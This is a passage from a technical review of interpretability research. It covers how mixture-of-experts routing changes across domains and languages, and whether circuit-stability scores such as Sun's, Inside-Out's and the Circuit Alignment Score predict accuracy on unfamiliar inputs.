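The second row shows a large strength change. The third shows a route change caused by two scores moving by only 0.1. The threshold here is part of the network, unlike the one in an autoencoder, and crossing it replaces an expert that supplied 38% of the mixture. But if experts B and C compute nearly the same thing, the output will barely change.

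The position of the cut-off can also determine whether two kinds of input appear to take different routes. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) points out that adding the same biases to the experts' scores for every input can change which experts are chosen without changing how the scores differ between groups of inputs. Suppose only the top expert runs, and familiar inputs score A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, while unfamiliar ones score A at 1.6 and B at 1.0. Both go to A. If B gets a bias of 0.8, familiar inputs still go to A, by 2.0 to 1.8, but unfamiliar ones go to B, by 1.8 to 1.6. A's score minus B's is 0.4 higher for familiar inputs with or without the bias, but the two kinds of input go to different experts only when the bias is added.

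If any difference in the set of chosen experts counted as a route change, route changes would appear almost everywhere. A layer that chooses 8 of 64 experts has about 4.4 billion possible sets, so two tokens from the same article will often use different ones. If the sets were chosen at random, two of them would share one expert on average. Comparing domains therefore requires measuring how often each expert runs in each domain, and how much those frequencies vary between two samples from a single domain.

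### Routing across subjects and languages

A change of subject seems to alter routing less than the word "expert" suggests. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports a "standing committee", a group of experts that run together across many domains. *RouterInterp* (2026) looked for features that predict when each expert runs, and found that each expert responds to features from many unrelated topics, although those features were somewhat more closely related than arbitrary collections. Across subsets of the Pile, routing stayed close to what the subsets' sizes alone would predict.

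These measurements are descriptive, and some of them mix changes in route with changes in strength. *The Illusion of Specialization* ranks experts by their expected routing weight in a domain. If an expert has a weight of zero when it doesn't run, one that runs for half of all tokens with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.05, the same as one that runs for a tenth of tokens with a weight of 0.5. An expert could therefore move from one pattern to the other without its score changing. Reporting both how often each expert runs and its average weight when it does would distinguish changes in route from changes in strength.

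*Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined models that process images and text, using medical, mathematical and satellite material. The router's weights declined smoothly from the highest-ranked expert to the lowest, and the top expert's average weight did not exceed 0.5 in any model. These profiles were similar across the three domains but differed more between text and images. A profile shows only how evenly the router spreads its weights, so two domains could have the same profile while using entirely different experts.

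Language affects routing more clearly. According to *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), models route tokens differently by language in their early and late layers, but use similar experts across languages in the middle layers. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that routing follows language families. The model used shared experts for languages with plenty of training data and relied more on language-specific experts for those with little, even though it performed worse in them. Of these comparisons, the one between languages is closest to a shift towards unfamiliar inputs, and it suggests that routing changes partially, depending on the layer.

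The match between unusual routes and weak performance has at least two explanations. The router may be sending rare languages to unsuitable experts, or it may be choosing the best available experts for signals that earlier layers have already processed badly. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the routes, but not just by observing them.

### Whether different experts do different work

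*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* describes such an intervention. While the model worked in another language, the intervention made the router more likely to select middle-layer experts that English text often activates for the same task. Performance rose by 1–2% across two tasks, three models and more than 15 languages. Similar interventions outside the middle layers, or in favour of experts specialised in multilingual text, made performance worse. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* also reports better performance from steering the middle layers towards shared experts, particularly between related languages.

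This is causal evidence that the choice of expert matters. The gains are small, though, so poor routing in the middle layers probably explains only a little of the weaker performance in other languages. Steering can also change the weight given to experts that were already active, so these results don't separate the effect of switching experts from the effect of giving more weight to the same ones.

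There are theoretical reasons to expect some division of labour among experts. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) analyses an idealised model whose training data fall into distinct clusters and whose router picks one expert at a time. After a certain phase of training, the router sends each cluster only to its own group of "professional" experts. Several experts in a group may still compete for the same inputs, and switching between them might be no more significant than swapping one of Pythia's interchangeable copying circuits for another. Switching to another cluster's experts would be a more meaningful change.

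A network can choose the same experts for two domains and still rely on different neurons within them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) compared the most important neurons for different domains and asked whether routing alone could explain the differences. If it could, the neurons within an expert would keep the same order of importance in every domain. If an expert contributed ten neurons to one domain's list and six to another's, all six would also be among the ten. The actual lists differed more than this, so domains also affect which neurons matter within an expert. The effect remained when the size of the routing weights was removed from the calculation.

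That is evidence of a route change at the level of neurons, and it could be a role change at the level of experts. But it is descriptive, and different neurons could still be doing equivalent work. Researchers could test this more directly by recording which experts a model uses for a familiar domain and an unfamiliar one, then forcing each domain's tokens through the other's experts. If performance fell on both domains, the experts would probably be doing different work. If it fell on neither, the route change would matter little for the output. If it fell only on the unfamiliar domain, that domain's usual experts would seem to have broader abilities than the familiar domain's experts, much as some circuits transfer in only one direction.

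Disabling an expert is simpler, but the result depends on whether another expert replaces it. In the example with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.4, researchers could set B's output to zero and leave the rest unchanged to measure what B contributes. Or they could remove B from the router's options, and C would replace it with a weight of about 0.35. If C does similar work, the output will hardly change, and B will seem unimportant even though it supplied over a third of the original mixture. The router in effect provides a backup for every expert, so both measurements are worth reporting, as with GPT-2 small's backup heads.

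## Whether a stable circuit predicts success on new inputs

If networks fail on unfamiliar inputs because they process those inputs with a different circuit, a network that keeps using the same circuit should keep giving correct answers. Researchers have used this idea to develop scores for predicting accuracy, first for language models and then for image classifiers.

### Measuring how stable a circuit is

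*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) introduces the idea with the odd-or-even task. A network could learn one procedure for strings of every length, such as changing its answer each time it reads a one. If it instead learns a different procedure for each length, it must fail at some length because its capacity is finite. For example, a network with 1,000 units that uses 10 of them for each length, starting from 1, has none left for strings of 101 digits.

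Although an unstable circuit can be a warning sign, a stable circuit does not guarantee success on new inputs. For example, a network that always answers "even" uses the same circuit at every input length and is wrong about half the time.

In an ordinary circuit, each edge is either in or out. Sun uses a soft circuit, which gives every edge a score:

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(full model)]

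L measures performance on one example, and the average covers all the examples of a task. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and calculates a soft circuit for each. The stability of the model is the average similarity between the soft circuits of two subtasks drawn at random:

stability = average of K(c₁, c₂)

A model is "ε-circuit stable" if this average exceeds ε for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Sun set K to Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two soft circuits rank the edges in the same order of importance and −1 if the order is reversed.

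The random draw favours common subtasks, so instability on rare ones hardly affects the result. This makes sense for a general measure of ability but is a drawback for studying distribution shift, where the rare inputs matter most.

Because K is a rank correlation, it also can't detect a uniform change in strength. If every edge's score halves on unfamiliar inputs, the order stays the same and K is 1. Some route changes barely lower K either. Gemma 2 2B, the model in Sun's main experiment, has more than 79,000 edges. If the 200 highest-ranked edges swapped places with the 200 lowest-ranked and the rest kept their order, K would still be 0.97. Conversely, noise among thousands of unimportant edges can lower K even if the route stays the same. Sun partly addressed this by also comparing circuits made from the 200 top-ranked components, which overlapped heavily for similar subtasks.

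### Adding longer numbers

Sun gave Gemma 2 2B addition problems in which each number had one to eight digits, which makes 64 subtasks. When Sun grouped subtasks whose soft circuits correlated at 0.6 or more, they formed roughly five families: both numbers the same length, lengths differing by one digit, a longer first number, a longer second number, and a second number with a single digit. With a threshold of 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed one family, which Sun takes as a sign that they share some important components.

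Addition gives the same answer in either order, so Sun expected a model that had learned this to use equivalent circuits for both orders. The circuits for a longer first number and a longer second number fell into different families, and accuracy often differed too. Sun tested 1,000 problems per subtask:

| Digits in the two numbers | Accuracy, longer number first | Accuracy, shorter number first |
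|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 70% | 47% |
| 6 and 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 7 and 2 | 62% | 43% |
| 8 and 1 | 69% | 71% |

The last row is an exception, because the two orders belong to different families but have almost the same accuracy. Different circuits would not prove that a model ignores the rule, either, because a model that first swapped the numbers would need extra edges for the swap.

The results for numbers of equal length support Sun's view in one respect. Accuracy was 48% for two seven-digit numbers but only 22% for a six-digit number plus a seven-digit one, so problem length alone can't explain the errors. However, accuracy within the equal-length family also fell, from 95% for single digits to 22% for eight digits. Sun describes the decline within families as smooth and suggests that errors build up as the model reuses the same components. If so, the circuit was stable and the model still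 failed on longer numbers.

Sun claims only a "potential causal link" between instability and failure. Something else could affect both, such as how often each kind of sum appeared in the training data.

A second experiment shows that circuit instability isn't always bad. Sun asked phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to evaluate logical expressions with and without brackets. If the only operator is "not", adding brackets cannot change the answer, but phi-1.5 used significantly different soft circuits for the two forms, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits differed again, but performance was much more stable. The same happened when Sun added "or". Sun considers different circuits appropriate in these cases because brackets can change the answer: "not (True and False)" is true, whereas "(not True) and False"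 is false.

The circuits therefore differed in all three cases, but performance dropped sharply in only one. Someone comparing the circuits could not have predicted which one without already knowing whether the model should treat the two forms alike.

Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and circuit stability on sports questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. But Sun divided the questions into five sets at random, so the result concerns stability across samples of one task, not across different kinds of input.

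### Forecasting the accuracy of vision transformers

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to vision transformers. It scores each edge by how much the network's class probabilities change, measured by KL divergence, when the edge's average signal replaces its actual one. It estimates these scores with a gradient-based method that doesn't require labelled images.

The first of their two measures, Dependency Depth Bias, helps to choose between trained models before deployment:

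Dependency Depth Bias = log(total score of deep edges / total score of shallow edges)

If the deep edges total 6 and the shallow ones 2, the value is ln(6/2), or about 1.1. Models with higher values tended to do better on unfamiliar images. The proposed explanation is that later layers represent abstract features that hold across different kinds of image, while early layers pick up shortcuts that work for only one kind. Because the measure depends on where a network's important edges lie, it can predict accuracy even if the network uses the same edges on new images.

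The second measure, the Circuit Shift Score, comes closer to Sun's idea. It measures the distance between one model's soft circuits on familiar images and its soft circuits on new ones. Researchers would use it to monitor a model after deployment. The version based on rank correlation worked best.

*Inside-Out* compares both measures with simpler predictors. Each cell in the table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit explains, followed by the Spearman rank correlation. ATC and MDE are scores calculated from a network's outputs. The Dependency Depth Bias figures use only edges into the output.

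| Images | Circuit measure | R² and rank correlation | Best simpler predictor | R² and rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | Depth Bias | 0.862, 0.897 | Accuracy on familiar images | 0.765, 0.878 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from different hospitals) | Depth Bias | 0.748, 0.820 | ATC | 0.588, 0.802 |
| PACS | Shift Score | 0.912, 0.983 | ATC | 0.645, 0.617 |
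| Camelyon17 | Shift Score | 0.519, 0.807 | MDE | 0.036, 0.273 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Shift Score | 0.723, 0.750 | MDE | 0.428, 0.717 |
| ImageNet variants | Shift Score | 0.953, 0.961 | ATC | 0.942, 0.957 |

On Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different locations, Dependency Depth Bias had an R² of 0.714 and a rank correlation of 0.838. Another version of the same measure came second.

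Peng and colleagues report average improvements of 13.4% before deployment and 34.1% after it. These seem to be percentage-point differences, since the average correlation across the data sets and three correlation measures rises from 0.632 to 0.766 before deployment and from 0.470 to 0.811 after it.

For choosing between models, Dependency Depth Bias has a smaller advantage than the averages suggest. On PACS, ranking models by their accuracy on familiar images works almost as well (0.878 against 0.897). The mix of models also makes prediction easier. According to the supplement to *Inside-Out*, models with random starting weights averaged 20% accuracy on unfamiliar PACS images and those with one type of pretraining averaged 24%, while those with the other four types averaged between 66% and 70%. A measure that only separated the two weak groups from the four strong ones would therefore correlate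 well with accuracy. Testing for correlations within a single type of pretraining would be harder to pass.

The Circuit Shift Score's result on PACS is based on only three styles of image. The model was trained on sketches, and Peng and colleagues made nine test sets by randomly splitting each of the other three styles into three subsets. A score that ranked the three styles correctly but ordered the subsets within each style at random would still have an average rank correlation of 0.9. The Camelyon17 result is more persuasive because it covers 34 slides and the simpler predictors did badly.

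The success of the rank-based version suggests that unfamiliar images change the relative importance of edges rather than weakening them all equally. The network may be using a different route, but unequal changes in strength along the same route would also reorder the edges. The fading signals that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers could therefore raise the Circuit Shift Score.

### Comparing the circuits of different classes

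A classifier can also fail because its circuits for different classes become too similar. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, account for this with a Circuit Alignment Score:

score = average similarity of same-class circuits across domains − average similarity of different-class circuits across domains

A domain is a kind of image, such as photographs or sketches. Suppose the similarity between the photograph and sketch circuits is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for horses, and comparing dogs in one domain with horses in the other gives 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average different-class similarity, or 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. It falls if a class's circuit changes between domains or if the dog and horse circuits become more alike.

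Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models, combining four designs, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. On PACS, the score's rank correlation with accuracy on the domain left out was 0.88. Three measures that compare activity rather than circuits had correlations of 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14. As in the previous study, some of the correlation may come from differences between types of model.

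They also proved that, for two models with different true average scores, the chance of ranking them wrongly is at most:

σ² / (M × m²)

M is the number of domains sampled, m is the true difference between the models' average scores, and σ is how much that difference varies between domains. If m is 0.1 and σ is 0.2, the limit is 10% with 40 domains. With four domains, the number in PACS, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out.

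The theorem concerns the ranking of models by score. To conclude that this matches their ranking by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that more accurate models always have higher scores, which they support with the experiments but don't prove. They also argue that perfect accuracy in every domain requires each class's circuit to stay the same across domains. This is hard to reconcile with the small networks that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to copy or recall, which mastered both rules with very different circuits.

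### Consistent circuits that are not specific

All these scores use similarity between circuits as a sign that the network is doing the same computation. Li and Subramani tested this assumption by measuring two properties separately. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Their circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while those of single neurons were specific but inconsistent. They found the same contrast with a second method of finding circuits. With that method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the circuits were made of heads and blocks, and by 26.8 points more when they were made of neurons.

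A small gap can be misleading if both ablations reduce accuracy almost to zero, because that leaves little room for a difference. Li and Subramani therefore also split each pair of circuits into shared parts and parts exclusive to each task. Removing the shared parts caused the largest loss on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive parts usually damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, since removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

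In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to tokens relevant to the current task. These shared components seem to do general processing that the model needs for many purposes.

High overlap is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Earlier research had found that in GPT-2 Medium, 78% of the heads in the circuit for choosing the right name also belonged to the circuit for a task about coloured objects, and had interpreted this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But addition and multiple-choice science questions also share most of their components in Li and Subramani's models, and nobody would expect them to share an algorithm. (The Pythia experiments showed the opposite problem, low overlap without different mechanisms.)

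The same research gives another reason to doubt that consistency measures ability. In OLMo-2-1B, the reuse of components across examples peaked within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. The model's accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, so a model can have a highly consistent circuit before it can do the task. For the same reason, the decline doesn't show that better models have less consistent circuits.

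### From forecasting failure to explaining it

A circuit score can predict accuracy without showing why the network fails. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a small circuit produced by additional training predicted the original model's errors with a median AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for the original circuit cut to the same number of edges. Both predictions depend on how strongly the circuit favours one answer over another, so neither figure measures a change of route.

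A network can also fail while its circuit stays stable. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines models whose training data fit two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring correct nesting. The sequence ")(" satisfies only the first rule, so a model that counts brackets would wrongly accept it, using the same circuit as before. The models' internal behaviour on familiar data helped predict which rule they would follow on new inputs.

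A circuit can also keep working when the full network does not. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a ResNet-101 classifier scored 0.07 on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. A circuit selected for its stability on ordinary photographs scored 0.94 on the same set with about a third of the network. The circuit does not reproduce the network's errors, so its success is little evidence of how the full network processes these images. The circuit may score higher because removing the rest of the network also removes evidence for competing answers, much as ablation removed the signal against "Mary" in GPT-2 small.

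To show that a route change causes errors, researchers would have to change the route without changing the input. They could identify edges that matter on unfamiliar images but not on familiar ones, then hold those edges at their average values for familiar images. If accuracy on the unfamiliar images rose, the new edges were probably causing errors. If it fell further, the new edges were compensating for a problem elsewhere. If it stayed the same, the route change was probably a side effect. As a control, researchers could hold an equal number of randomly chosen edges constant. They could also restore weakened signals to their usual strength to test the main alternative explanation, that the weakened signals cause the errors.

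Researchers have done parts of this. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traced the circuits behind typographic attacks, where misleading text in a picture causes a wrong classification, and corrected the behaviour by steering the model. Others have removed features that represent misleading cues from a language model's circuit to change how it generalises. The closest experiment on routes steered mixture-of-experts models towards experts used for English, but it could not distinguish a switch of experts from a change in their weights.

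Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on a case where a circuit score had predicted the failure. Sun's addition problems would be a good place to start, because swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer but lowers accuracy from 70% to 47% when one number has six digits and the other has two. Researchers could patch signals from the easier order into the edges that differ between the two circuits and measure how much of the 23-point gap disappears.
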